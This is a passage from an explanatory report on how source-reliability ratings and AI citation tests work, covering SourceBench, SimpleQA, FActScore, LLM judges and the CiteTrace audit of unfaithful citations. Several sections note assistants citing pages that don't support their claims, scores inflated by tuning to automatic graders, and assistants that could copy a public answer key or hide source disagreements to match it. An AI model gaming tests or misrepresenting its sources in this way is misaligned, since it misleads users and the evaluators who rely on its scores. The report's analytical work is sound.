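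A more serious problem is that the formula gives 87.4 to a page with the lowest possible mark for accuracy and full marks for everything else. That is higher than the average for every system except GPT-5. A well-designed, up-to-date page from a famous publisher can therefore score highly while giving dangerous medical advice. Anyone using SourceBench to choose sources would do better to set a minimum accuracy score than to rely on the total.

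Even the accuracy score depends partly on appearances, because the judge reads the page but doesn't open the documents it cites. A false claim with respectable references can therefore score well. The Wikipedia article about Alan MacMasters, a fictitious inventor of the toaster, had several such references. The register of births that gives Quillane's real birth year might score lower than the newspaper on some measures, because it has no named author and nobody has updated the entry since 1976. Any page on a .gov or .edu address automatically gets 5 for domain authority, including a student's personal page on a university site.

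### Language models as raters of news sites

Having a language model rate whole news sites would be much cheaper than paying analysts. For an updated version of their 2023 study, *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, Yang and Menczer tested nine models that OpenAI, Google and Meta released in 2024. They gave each model only a web address, such as reuters.com, and asked for a credibility score from 0 to 1, or −1 if it didn't know the site. They compared the scores for 7,523 sites with existing expert ratings.

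Their measure of agreement was Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order in which two raters place the sites:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² ÷ [n(n² − 1)]

*n* is the number of sites and *d* is the difference between a site's two positions (the formula assumes no ties). The result is 1 if the orders match, about 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. If experts rank five sites from best to worst, a model that swaps the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth gets 0.8. A model that swaps the first with the third and the fourth with the fifth gets 0.5.

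On the 3,077 sites that every model rated, the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with the experts' ratings. A second model's agreement with the first is therefore weak evidence that a rating is right. Yang and Menczer suspect that the models agree because they were trained on much of the same text.

Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's website, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund, which is aldf.org. Within each company's range, larger models were more likely than smaller ones to decline to rate unfamiliar sites rather than guess. All the models had less information about unpopular sites, which matters because most of the sites in Allaham and Diakopoulos's audit of AI answers were obscure.

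Loru and colleagues gave three models more information by including the text of each site's homepage. They compared the models' ratings of 2,302 English-language news sites with NewsGuard's. The models identified 85–97% of the sites that NewsGuard considers unreliable. They were less accurate on reliable sites, and GPT-4o mini incorrectly rated 33% of those unreliable. Corrections policies and ownership are hard to judge from a homepage, which may explain some of the errors.

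The models also had to list words from the homepage that had influenced their verdict. For reliable sites, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 often listed "local news", which is easy to fake, as the "pink slime" sites in NewsGuard's election test show.

More recent results look better. Wenzel Neves, Jakob and Schmitt (2026), in *News Credibility Assessment by LLMs and Humans*, asked three open-weight models to rate 27 American and 20 German outlets. Their ratings correlated with MBFC's factual ratings at 0.80–0.84 for the American outlets and 0.86–0.93 for the German ones. But most of these outlets were well known enough to appear in opinion surveys, and the models may have memorized MBFC's ratings. GPT-OSS, one of the three, named MBFC 88 times when explaining its ratings. Memorized ratings can help with famous newspapers, but not with sites that nobody has rated.

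### Political skew in the models' ratings

Yang and Menczer also compared each model's ratings with the experts' for 2,683 sites with a known political leaning in the United States. Relative to the experts, seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites significantly more favorably than right-leaning ones. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed this skew, while telling it to answer as an independent removed or reduced the skew and brought the ratings closer to the experts'. Loru and colleagues similarly found that all three models they tested were more likely to rate a site as unreliable, when NewsGuard rates it as reliable, if it leaned right.

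These comparisons treat the experts' ratings as neutral. The models' real skew is larger than measured if the experts favour the left, as some conservatives believe, and smaller if they favour the right.

Wenzel Neves and colleagues also compared MBFC's ratings with public trust. For the American outlets, the correlation was 0.72 among Democrats, 0.77 among independents and −0.47 among Republicans, though the last figure was not statistically significant. They suggest that models may seem left-leaning because the models agree with experts, whose views happen to be closer to those of the left. That is possible, but a correlation can't show whether Democrats trust accurate outlets or experts trust outlets that Democrats like.

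Mixtral, another of the three models, had a correlation of 0.84 with MBFC but only 0.08 with independents. If both figures came from one set of ratings, the second would have to be at least 0.3, because MBFC and independents agreed so closely. The models probably rated each outlet again on each survey's scale and produced different ratings. How a researcher words the scale may therefore matter as much as the model's politics.

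### How far do the rating systems agree?

Human experts agree with one another more than models agree with them. Yang and Menczer took their expert ratings from Lin and colleagues, who in 2023 compared six sets of news website ratings, including those of NewsGuard, MBFC and the media-rating company Ad Fontes. Lin and colleagues found the six sets highly consistent and combined them into a single list of 11,520 sites.

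The agreement among the six sets of ratings is good evidence that experts can sort news sites into roughly the same order. The evidence would be stronger if the sets were all independent, but one of them, the Iffy index of unreliable sources, is built from MBFC's ratings. The experts may also share assumptions, such as a preference for sites that publish a corrections policy.

Two raters can rank sources in the same order and still disagree about which ones are reliable enough to cite. In January 2019, two years after Wikipedia's editors had deprecated the Daily Mail, NewsGuard changed its label for the paper's website from red to green, meaning that the site generally maintained basic standards. An assistant that excluded every source Wikipedia had deprecated would have blocked the site, while one that accepted every green label could have cited it. Both raters might still have placed it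 below Reuters and above a site that invents stories.

Disagreement is also most common in the middle of the scale, where readers most need help. In Loru and colleagues' test, the models' ratings matched MBFC's for more than 90% of the sites that MBFC rates high or low in credibility. Of the medium sites, GPT-4o mini classified 75% as unreliable, Llama 3.1 66% and Gemini 1.5 Flash about half.

### Three links, two claims

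Suppose an assistant answers two questions about Quillane. It says she played the second lead in a thriller, which is true, and that her asthma drug has no side effects, which is false. For each answer it cites the same three pages: Quillane's Wikipedia biography, the IMDb trivia page for the thriller, and a Daily Mail interview. All three mention the role and repeat her remark about the drug.

The table shows the site's grade on Wikipedia's list and an invented but plausible set of marks under SourceBench's rules. The content marks are for relevance, accuracy and neutrality, in that order.

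| Page | Claim | Wikipedia's list | Content marks | Other five marks, total | SourceBench score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biography | Film role | Generally unreliable | 5, 4, 5 | 23 | 93 |
| Wikipedia biography | Drug | Generally unreliable | 3, 1, 5 | 23 | 77 |
| IMDb trivia page | Film role | Generally unreliable | 4, 3, 4 | 17 | 71 |
| IMDb trivia page | Drug | Generally unreliable | 3, 1, 4 | 17 | 61 |
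| Daily Mail interview | Film role | Deprecated | 5, 4, 3 | 21 | 82 |
| Daily Mail interview | Drug | Deprecated | 3, 1, 3 | 21 | 66 |

Wikipedia's list gives each page the same grade for both claims. An assistant that followed it would rightly avoid all three pages for the drug, but it would also avoid them for the role, which all three have correct. The list's purpose partly explains this. Wikipedia grades itself low partly because it bans circular references, which don't matter to a reader who only wants to know who was in a film.

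SourceBench's scores fall when the claim changes, but not far enough. The Wikipedia biography scores 77 as a source for a false medical claim, more than the IMDb page scores for a true film credit. Five of its eight measures describe the page or its publisher and stay the same whatever the question is.

Grading a whole website can obscure differences in reliability between its pages. IMDb's cast lists for released films are much better evidence than its trivia pages, but both get the same grade because they share a web domain. Wikipedia's editors can make finer distinctions. For example, they rate Behind the Voice Actors, a website about voice acting, as generally reliable for role credits in particular.

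### Good articles on poor sites

Critics of site-wide ratings point out that poor sites publish many accurate articles. Some editors opposed the Daily Mail's deprecation, arguing that it was reliable on certain subjects and may have been better in the past. If four in five of a site's stories are accurate, an assistant that refuses to cite the site excludes four accurate stories for every inaccurate one.

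How much that matters depends on the alternatives. An assistant loses almost nothing by citing Reuters instead if Reuters has reported the same event, but if the poor site has the only interview with a witness, excluding it could remove the best evidence. Wikipedia's list allows for this in principle, with a warning that context matters "tremendously" and that generally unreliable sources may still be useful, but a program that reads only the category will miss the warning.

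Trusting everything on a reliable site is also a mistake. In mid-2025, Wikipedia's list rated USA Today's staff articles generally reliable but included a caution that some of its outside contributors had little editorial oversight. Under the list's guidance, editors were to judge each story on Yahoo! News, which republishes work from many outlets, by its original publisher. An assistant that looks up only the web address would give every article on a site the same rating.

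### Beyond English-language news

Most of the evidence on ratings comes from the United States or from sites in English. NewsGuard also rates sites in several other languages, including French, German and Italian, but MBFC's coverage is patchy. When Wenzel Neves and colleagues looked up 40 German outlets from a public survey, they found MBFC ratings for only 20. They also warn that MBFC's left-right scale was designed mainly for American politics and may not suit a country with many parties.

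Wikipedia's list applies only to the English edition. The Persian edition relies heavily on Iranian state media, some of which English-language editors have deprecated. In 2022 an EU team that tracks disinformation reported that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions were citing pro-Russian sites that the English edition had blacklisted. An assistant that answers in Spanish and assumes every edition of Wikipedia applies the same standard could pass on claims from sources that English-language editors had already rejected.

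### Charges of political bias

In June 2024, after a two-month discussion among 120 editors, Wikipedia rated the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. The editor who summed up the discussion wrote that the ADL had acted as a pro-Israeli advocacy group and had published misinformation on the conflict without retracting it. The ADL called the decision part of a campaign to delegitimise it, and more than 40 Jewish organisations objected. The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions.

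Wikipedia's editors still consider the ADL generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States, and roughly reliable on antisemitism where Israel and Zionism are not involved, although some headlines suggested that Wikipedia had banned it altogether. The rating's narrow scope contradicts the charge that editors rejected the organisation wholesale, but it doesn't resolve critics' complaint that nobody knows who the volunteers are or whether those who took part were impartial.

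In 2025 the Media Research Center, an American conservative group, called the list a blacklist of right-leaning outlets. Editors have also deprecated left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats and The Grayzone, and in 2025 they raised the rating of the conservative Free Beacon's recent work. These examples show that political leaning alone doesn't decide a rating, but not that editors apply the same threshold to both sides. Testing that would require comparing left-leaning and right-leaning outlets with similar records of error.

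Conservative critics say NewsGuard's scores steer advertisers away from right-leaning publishers. NewsGuard replies that it applies the same nine criteria to everyone and has given high scores to conservative sites. In 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded documents from NewsGuard. The FTC also made the advertising group Omnicom agree, as a condition of a merger, not to steer advertising according to publishers' political views. NewsGuard sued the FTC in February 2026, arguing that the agency was punishing it for protected speech.

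The lawsuit is about what the government may do to a company that publishes ratings, so no ruling in it can establish whether the ratings are fair. A better test would be to take random articles from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, remove the names, have people of different political views check the facts, and compare the error rates with the scores. By contrast, NewsGuard's analysts, MBFC's raters and Wikipedia's editors all know whose work they are judging.

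## How is a cited answer tested?

A reliability rating describes a publisher and can be produced without reading any AI answers. To check a particular answer, researchers use one of two tests. In a test of support, they compare each statement with the pages it cites. This measures faithfulness to those pages but can't show whether the statements are true. In a test of correctness, which is meant to show whether the answer is true, they compare it with a key, a list of answers they believe to be right. However, the people who compiled the best-known keys relied heavily on Wikipedia.

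### From an answer to two percentages

To test whether citations support an answer, testers usually split the answer into statements, fetch the pages each statement cites, and decide whether those pages entail it. A page entails a statement if anyone who accepts everything on the page must also accept the statement.

*Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023) turned these decisions into two percentages that later researchers adopted. Liu, Zhang and Liang judged each sentence as a statement, using Rashkin and colleagues' "according to the page" test. They left out only sentences that make no claim about the outside world, such as an offer to tell the user more. Even "The Pope is Catholic" needed a source, because what is obvious to one reader may not be to another.

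Citation recall is the share of statements that their links fully support:

citation recall = fully supported statements ÷ all statements about the outside world

Citation precision is the share of links that help to support their statements:

citation precision = (F + P) ÷ N

*N* is the number of links in the answer, and *F* is the number that fully support their statement on their own. *P* is the number of links that each support part of a statement, counted only when the links together support all of it and no single link does.

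An assistant could get high recall but very low precision by attaching every page on the web to every sentence, or perfect precision but low recall by correctly citing one page and leaving the rest of its answer without links. Liu and colleagues therefore also combined the two measures in an F1 score, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

### Five statements and six links

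Suppose an assistant writes five sentences about Dora Quillane and attaches six links:

| Statement | Links | What the pages contain | Fully supported? | Links that count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quillane was born in 1979 | Wikipedia; newspaper profile | Both give 1979 | Yes | 2 |
| She played the second lead in a thriller and won a festival prize for it | IMDb; the festival's website | IMDb gives the role, the festival gives the prize | Yes, together | 2 |
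| Her asthma drug has no side effects | Newspaper profile | Repeats her remark | Yes | 1 |
| She trained at a drama school in Leeds and graduated in 2000 | Fan page | Gives the school but not the year | No | 0 |
| She lives in Cardiff | None | – | No | 0 |

The links fully support three of the five statements, so citation recall is 3 ÷ 5, or 60%. Three links fully support their statements and two more do so as a pair, so citation precision is (3 + 2) ÷ 6, or 83%. The F1 score is 70%.

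Now suppose all six links lead instead to word-for-word copies of the relevant passages on websites that print whatever an advertiser pays for. Recall is still 60% and precision 83%, because both formulas depend only on whether a page's text supports the statement. The false claim about the asthma drug counts as a success in both cases. Seo and colleagues criticize tests of this kind for the same reason.

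A better source can lower the score. If the assistant kept its sentence about the drug but cited a medical leaflet that lists side effects, the leaflet would contradict the sentence. Recall would fall to 40% and precision to 67%, although a reader who followed the link would now learn the truth.

The scores also depend on how testers split the answer. The sentence about drama school contains two facts, and the fan page supports one of them. If the testers split the five sentences into seven facts, the links support five of them, and recall for the same answer rises from 60% to 71%. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 facts per sentence in ChatGPT's writing, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported facts with unsupported ones.

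### Replacing people with a program

Checking every link by hand is slow and expensive. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, handed the job to an entailment model, a program trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the second follows from the first. Let φ(*p*, *s*) be 1 if the program decides that passage *p* entails statement *s*, and 0 if it doesn't. A statement counts towards recall if

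φ(all its cited passages joined together, *s*) = 1

A link is "irrelevant" if both of these hold:

φ(its own passage, *s*) = 0

φ(the other cited passages joined together, *s*) = 1

A link counts towards precision if its statement is fully supported and the link isn't irrelevant.

If the program makes no mistakes, the answer about Quillane again gets 60% and 83%. But the two rules give different results if the assistant adds a film review that also mentions her role in the thriller. Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the review is one more useful partial source, so precision rises to 6 ÷ 7, or 86%. Under Gao and colleagues' rule, the review and the IMDb page are both irrelevant because each could replace the other, so neither counts and precision falls to 4 ÷ 7, or 57%. Citation precision figures are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same rule.

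*ALiiCE*, a 2024 paper on citations within sentences, describes a related problem. If one cited passage supports a whole sentence and another supports only its second half, the program marks the second passage as redundant, even if the assistant correctly placed its link beside that half.

Gao and colleagues also tried two ways of cheating. They used the top search result as the answer, with a link to itself, and then did the same with only its first two sentences. Both answers got almost perfect citation scores, so they would have passed a test that measured only support. The full passage lost marks on a separate test of fluency because it was unnaturally long, and the two sentences lost marks because they left out too many of the expected answers.

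### How well do the judges agree?

Liu and colleagues paid 34 people to judge answers, and judging each answer took about four minutes. They collected three judgments on each of 250 answers, and on these, pairs of judges agreed more than 82% of the time.

Raw agreement can look better than it is, because two judges who almost always say "supported" will often agree by chance. Researchers correct for this with Cohen's kappa:

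κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Gao and colleagues' program had a kappa of 0.698 with human judges on recall and 0.525 on precision. Agreement was lower on precision partly because the program can only answer yes or no, so it can't detect partial support.

The program became less trustworthy when Gao and colleagues used it to choose answers. They generated four answers to each question and kept the one with the highest automatic recall. On one set of questions, the program had put recall at 75.3% without this selection, and people had put it at 74.7%. With selection, the program's figure rose to 83.9%, but people put recall at only 79.3%. If a developer trains an assistant to score well on an automatic test, part of the measured improvement will probably not be real.

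Researchers have since replaced entailment models with LLM judges in much of this work, hoping for more accurate and flexible checks, according to the survey *Large Language Model Sourcing* (2025). The largest comparison of LLM judges with people, *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), is less reassuring. It compared GPT-4o with trained human judges on 6,742 pairs of a sentence and a cited passage. Each pair was graded as full, partial or no support.

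GPT-4o and the human judge gave the same grade 56% of the time. Based on the published totals for each grade, they would have agreed about 34% of the time by chance, which makes kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, about 0.33. GPT-4o was also more lenient. It found no support in 18% of cases, compared with 35% for the human judges, so an audit that used GPT-4o alone could have reported about half as many completely unsupported citations.

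On another 4,165 pairs, the human judges saw GPT-4o's grade before choosing their own, and agreement rose to 72%. Part of the increase may have come from judges avoiding careless mistakes, but people also tend to accept a suggested answer, so it's weak evidence that GPT-4o was right.

To find out which judgments were wrong, Thakur and colleagues gave 537 of the disputed pairs to another human judge to assess from scratch. This judge agreed with GPT-4o in about half of the cases and with the original human judge in about a third. One human judge had wrongly found no support for a sentence saying that Taylor Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated, although the passage gave both ages. Another had found full support for a sentence about Swift and Harry Styles that the passage didn't back up, perhaps relying on memory. GPT-4o made different mistakes, such as overlooking the end of a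 sentence or rating a passage as partial support when it merely had the same theme.

One extra judge can't settle whether the people or GPT-4o judged better overall, but the results show that human labels aren't a perfect standard. A second language model is a poor tiebreaker. Llama 3.1 agreed with GPT-4o far more than with the people, which could mean that GPT-4o was right or that the two models make the same mistakes.

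LLM judges are better at ranking assistants than at grading single citations. Thakur and colleagues compared 45 systems and found that GPT-4o's ranking had a Kendall's tau of at least 0.79 with the human ranking. If there are no ties, that means the two rankings agreed on which system was better in about nine out of ten pairs. A lenient judge can still rank systems well if it is equally lenient to all of them.

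Other studies report closer agreement. Seo and colleagues compared GPT-4o mini's judgments of 200 citations with the majority view of three people and got a kappa of 0.858. But 140 of the 200 were meant to be clear cases, either fully supported or fabricated, while most of Thakur and colleagues' disputes involved partial support. Results also depend on what counts as a failure. Seo and colleagues score statements from 5 (supported) to 1 (fabricated) and count only 1 and 2 as failures, so a statement that reverses a claim on the cited page can pass with a 3.

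*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) tested three newer judges, Gemini-3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. The judges agreed with one human annotator on 90–95% of claims and with a second on 80–90%. GPT-5.2 rejected 12 claims that the second annotator had accepted, apparently because it applied the rule against overstatement more strictly.

| Judge | Compared with | Agreement |
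|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, recall (Gao and colleagues) | People | 85.1%, κ = 0.698 |
| Entailment model, precision (Gao and colleagues) | People | 77.6%, κ = 0.525 |
| GPT-4o (Thakur and colleagues) | People working from scratch | 56%, κ ≈ 0.33 |
| GPT-4o (Thakur and colleagues) | People who saw its grades | 72% |
| GPT-4o mini (Seo and colleagues) | Majority of three people | κ = 0.858 |
| Three models from 2025–26 (*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search*) | Two people, separately | 80–95% |

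The newer models may be better judges, but the table can't establish that, because the studies used different material and different grades.

### Blocked, shortened and changed pages

A judge also needs the text of the cited page, but Seo and colleagues' software failed to fetch 41.7% of the 396,670 cited addresses it tried. Almost half of the failures came from pages that blocked automated visitors or needed a full browser to display, and another quarter were PDFs or office documents. Expired or unreachable domains made up only 0.5%. A failed download is weak evidence that a link is broken or invented, because many of these pages would open normally for a reader.

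The software also missed 67.9% of forum and question-and-answer pages but only 19.6% of news pages. As a result, forums fell from 16.6% of the sources to 8.6% of those the judge could assess.

Testers must then decide how to score pages the software can't fetch. If the fan page about Quillane's training blocks the software and the testers leave that statement out, the answer's recall rises from 60% to 75% and its precision from 83% to 100%. If they count every missing page as a failure, assistants lose marks for citing sites that block automated software. Seo and colleagues left out the 36.8% of citations whose pages they couldn't fetch. Depending on what those pages contained, the true failure rate could lie anywhere in a range 36.8 percentage points wide.

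Seo and colleagues call their failure rates lower bounds because the missing pages were often forums and blogs. That is a good reason to expect more unsuitable sources among the missing pages, but little reason to expect more unfaithful citations, because a forum post can support a statement as well as any other page.

Their method might overstate how often some assistants' citations are unfaithful. When an assistant marked its citations with a symbol in the text, as those from OpenAI, xAI and Perplexity did, the software took the two sentences before the symbol. If the link was meant only for the second sentence, the judge could mark it down for failing to support the first.

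Long pages can also cause errors. Seo and colleagues kept at most 50,000 characters of each page, or roughly 8,000 words, so a fact near the end of a very long Wikipedia article could look made up. Entailment models can process much less text. In an example from *ALiiCE*, the cited passages were together too long for the model, so it may have judged the statement without the evidence. Splitting pages into short passages avoids this, but a passage may say "she" without naming the person.

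The page may also have changed since the assistant read it. Suppose a Wikipedia editor corrects Quillane's birth year to 1976 the day after the assistant cites the article for 1979. A tester who opens the link a week later will wrongly record an unfaithful citation. An edit could also hide a real failure by making the page match an answer it didn't originally support. There appears to be no published figure for how often this happens. Testers can limit the problem by saving each page when they collect the answer, and for Wikipedia they can look up the old version in the article's history.

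Some tests avoid the live web. Gao and colleagues used a copy of Wikipedia from December 20, 2018, for two of their three sets of questions. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of AI models, describes a test called FACTS Grounding, which supplies the documents, up to 32,000 tokens at a time. Three language models from different companies then judge whether the answer relies only on those documents. Everyone can see the same text in such tests, but they don't measure how well an assistant handles pages it finds itself.

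### Testing against an answer key

SimpleQA is a set of 4,326 short factual questions from OpenAI, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Wei, Nguyen and colleagues designed it to measure what models know without looking anything up (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024).

An "AI trainer", a person paid to write the material, wrote each question and answer and linked to a supporting page. A second trainer answered the question without seeing the first answer and supplied one to three more links. Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the links came from at least two web domains.

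A language model grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. The overall score uses the F1 formula to combine the share of all questions a model gets right with the share it gets right among those it attempts. A model that gets 80% of its attempted questions right needs to get only 19% of all questions right to score about 30%, the same as a model that answers every question and gets 30% right.

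Wei and colleagues counted the questions that had at least one link to each of the most common sites:

| Site | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | About 3,500 | 81% |
| Fandom, which hosts encyclopedias written by fans | 410 | 9% |
| British universities (addresses ending in ac.uk) | 154 | 4% |
| IMDb | 121 | 3% |

One question asks for the surname of the psychiatrist who prescribes medication for Marie Hanson's blackouts in season 1, episode 20 of the television series *Ally McBeal*. The answer in the key is Peters, and the references are two links to the same page of a fan wiki for the show and one link to IMDb. These satisfy the rule about two domains, although anyone can contribute to either site.

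The answer may well be right, since viewers can check it against the episode, but in other cases the rule fails completely. For the birth date of David Sweet, a Canadian politician, the key lists Wikipedia, DBpedia and a third site. DBpedia is a database extracted from Wikipedia, and the third link leads to a copy of the Wikipedia article. For the date of the 1985 mayoral election in St. Louis, the two references are the Wikipedia article and the same article on WikiRoulette, a site that displays Wikipedia pages. Both dates may be correct, but in each case the references have different domain names and only one source.

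### How many of the answers are wrong?

Wei and colleagues had a third trainer answer 1,000 of the questions. After excluding mistakes by the grader and the trainer, they found real problems with 2.8% of them and estimated that the whole set had an error rate of around 3%. Some of these problem questions were ambiguous, and for others reputable sources disagreed. For example, History.com and Wikipedia disagree about when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

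This check is good at catching unclear questions and errors that some pages contradict. It can't catch an error that every page repeats, because the third trainer searched the same web as the other two. If SimpleQA asked for Quillane's birth year, the first trainer might find 1979 on Wikipedia, the second might find it in the newspaper, and the third would confirm it.

The search for hard questions may also have raised the share of questions with wrong answers. Trainers could keep a question only if at least one of four model responses was wrong when judged against their own answer. Suppose they draft 1,000 questions, get 20 of the answers wrong, and try each question on one model. If the model fails 40% of the 980 questions with correct answers, 392 of those are kept. But on the other 20, the model is marked wrong whenever it gives the true answer, so all 20 could be kept, and the share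 of wrong answers would rise from 2% to almost 5%. The second trainer would catch some of them. The effect also disappears if the model has learned the same mistake as the trainer.

Researchers at Google later cleaned up the set. In September 2025, Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, cut it to 1,000 questions:

| Reason for removal | Questions removed | Questions left |
|---|---|---|
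| Shared a source page with another question | 1,231 | 3,095 |
| Too similar to another question | 431 | 2,664 |
| Source site restricted how AI companies use its pages | 809 | 1,855 |
| Balancing of topics and types of answer | 637 | 1,218 |
| Ambiguous question or conflicting sources, non-numeric answer | 101 | 1,117 |
| Conflicting sources, numeric answer | 44 | 1,073 |
| Too easy for leading models | 73 | 1,000 |

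The original set was repetitive, with 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, for example. Haas and colleagues dropped 145 of the last 1,218 questions, or 12%, because of ambiguity or conflicting sources, and corrected others. That is four times the original estimate of 3%, but the figures aren't directly comparable. They had deliberately kept hard questions at earlier stages, which could have raised the share of faulty ones. They also dropped numeric questions if any source differed from the key by more than 5%.

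Small changes to the marking rules can also change a model's score. When Haas and colleagues began accepting a range of numbers, so that 8,333 would count as correct when the answer key gives 8,282, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions.

SimpleQA Verified is a cleaner test, but not a more independent one. Haas and colleagues looked for conflicts by comparing the reference pages with the answers of several search-augmented models, which may well have used the same Wikipedia articles. They take the prominence of established encyclopedias among the remaining references as a sign that the sources are credible and varied. Encyclopedias may be credible, but relying heavily on them doesn't make the sources varied. Removing sites that restrict AI companies could have increased that reliance, because it removed some of the alternatives to Wikipedia.

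### Wikipedia as the only evidence

Min and colleagues built this dependence into FActScore, their test of longer texts. They asked AI systems for biographies of 183 people with Wikipedia pages, split each biography into single facts, and checked the facts against the English Wikipedia alone:

FActScore of a biography = facts that Wikipedia supports ÷ all facts in the biography

A system's score is its average over the biographies it writes, excluding refusals. Min and colleagues define the score relative to a source that its users trust, and don't claim that it measures truth. They chose Wikipedia because it covers many people and is reasonably self-consistent.

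FActScore treats a fact that Wikipedia omits the same as a false claim. One biography said that the actress Julia Faye appeared in *Cleopatra* (1934). The annotators marked this as unsupported because her Wikipedia article didn't mention the film and the film's article didn't mention her. A minor film role that IMDb lists correctly would also be marked as unsupported if Wikipedia's editors had considered it too trivial to include.

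Wikipedia's own mistakes can also affect the result. Min and colleagues examined 30 facts from Perplexity's biographies that the annotators had marked as unsupported. In one case, a table in the Wikipedia article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala listed one award for the film *Kick*, but the article's text mentioned several and cited a news story that didn't support that claim. Perplexity had repeated the text. One case in 30 is too few to estimate how often this happens, and the sample couldn't include errors that Perplexity copied and the annotators accepted.

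### Scoring well by finding the key's page

Min and colleagues point out that Perplexity, which could search the web, should have had a perfect FActScore if it had copied the right Wikipedia pages. Search can also make SimpleQA Verified too easy. Haas and colleagues found that models with search tools score almost perfectly on it, and recommend it only for testing models without them. *Thomson* still used it that way in August 2026.

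An almost perfect score with search switched on is good evidence that an assistant can find a relevant page and read it correctly. But when the assistant retrieves the same page a trainer took the answer from, the grader is in effect comparing that page with itself, and the answers would match even if the page were wrong. The questions and answers are also public, so an assistant could find the answer key itself.

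Suppose the key gives 1979 for Quillane's birth year, and three assistants answer the question. The grades follow SimpleQA Verified's rules:

| Answer | Pages cited | Do the pages support it? | Grade against the key | True? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Wikipedia | Yes | Correct | No |
| 1976 | Register of births | Yes | Incorrect | Yes |
| Sources disagree between 1976 and 1979 | Register of births and Wikipedia | Yes | Not attempted | Yes, but it doesn't settle the year |

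The test of support can't distinguish between these answers, and the answer key gives credit to the only false one. An assistant tuned to do well on such a test would learn to use Wikipedia over the register and to leave out any mention of a disagreement.

Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with their questions from Reddit, because an assistant could have found the original thread and copied a reply. So they also watched for new questions and put each one to the assistants before search engines could index the thread. This prevents copying but doesn't supply a right answer, and they didn't grade correctness. Grading correctness requires a source that doesn't depend on the pages the assistants read, such as the *Ally McBeal* episode itself or the register of births.

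## How often do citations fail, and in what way?

Published failure rates for AI citations run from 1% to more than 90%, partly because the assistants differ and partly because researchers define failure differently. Some count only links to pages that contradict the answer, others count any link that doesn't support it, and others count whole answers with at least one fault.

### CiteTrace

The largest audit is CiteTrace, which Seo and colleagues published in May 2026. Between March 26 and April 9, they put 11,200 questions to ten models from five companies. The questions came from 28 communities on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and covered subjects from medicine and law to bicycle repair. Seo and colleagues chose subjects where businesses have a motive to slant information and excluded films, games and history, so the rates they found may not hold for questions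 about an actor like Dora Quillane.

The models produced 112,000 answers with about 1.27 million citations, and the researchers could check 761,495 of them. GPT-4o mini gave each of these three scores from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a failure.

On faithfulness, 30.6% of the citations failed. For 24.5% of all citations, the judge couldn't find the claim on the page at all, and for another 6.1% it found only loosely related text. Exaggerations (7.1%) and direct contradictions (1.1%) counted as passes under the scoring rules. On suitability, 27.1% failed, mostly with a score of 2 rather than 1. Only 5.1% failed because the page's purpose didn't fit the question.

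In one case, Grok correctly described the layers of YOLO, an image-recognition program, but linked to a tutorial that doesn't mention them.

| Model | Average links per answer | Unfaithful links | Unsuitable links | Answers with an unfaithful link | Answers with any failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.3 | 12.3% | 30.1% | 35.6% | 71.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.7 | 13.1% | 31.7% | 62.9% | 89.5% |
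| Perplexity Sonar Reasoning Pro | 6.8 | 18.0% | 31.5% | 56.4% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 7.2 | 30.0% | 33.5% | 64.8% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 12.7 | 33.1% | 30.1% | 87.8% | 94.0% |
| Perplexity Sonar | 11.4 | 34.1% | 30.0% | 87.1% | 94.0% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, without reasoning | 8.8 | 40.5% | 24.8% | 90.1% | 95.0% |
| GPT-5 | 5.8 | 42.3% | 8.0% | 80.9% | 84.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, with reasoning | 9.0 | 42.6% | 24.6% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
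| GPT-5 mini | 6.4 | 44.9% | 14.2% | 85.7% | 89.7% |

GPT-5 took 41.8% of its citations from official institutions and 5.3% from blogs and social media, but the pages it cited often didn't contain the claims it attached to them. Claude Haiku took only 12.8% from official institutions and 31.8% from blogs and social media, but the judge usually found support for its claims on the cited page.

Seo and colleagues call this a trade-off between faithfulness and suitability. But models from the same company get similar scores, so the pattern rests on about five independent cases rather than ten. The pattern also has exceptions. GPT-5 did better than GPT-5 mini on both measures, and Perplexity's reasoning model gave unfaithful links about half as often as its ordinary one, with almost no change in suitability.

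### How much of the contrast is real?

The method probably exaggerates the difference in faithfulness. The software tested two sentences for each of OpenAI's links, which could count against GPT-5. For Anthropic's models, the paper lists the "cited_text" field as the material tested, but in Anthropic's search tool that field holds an extract from the cited page, not a sentence from the answer. If Seo and colleagues used the field as listed, the judge was comparing each page with text copied from that page.

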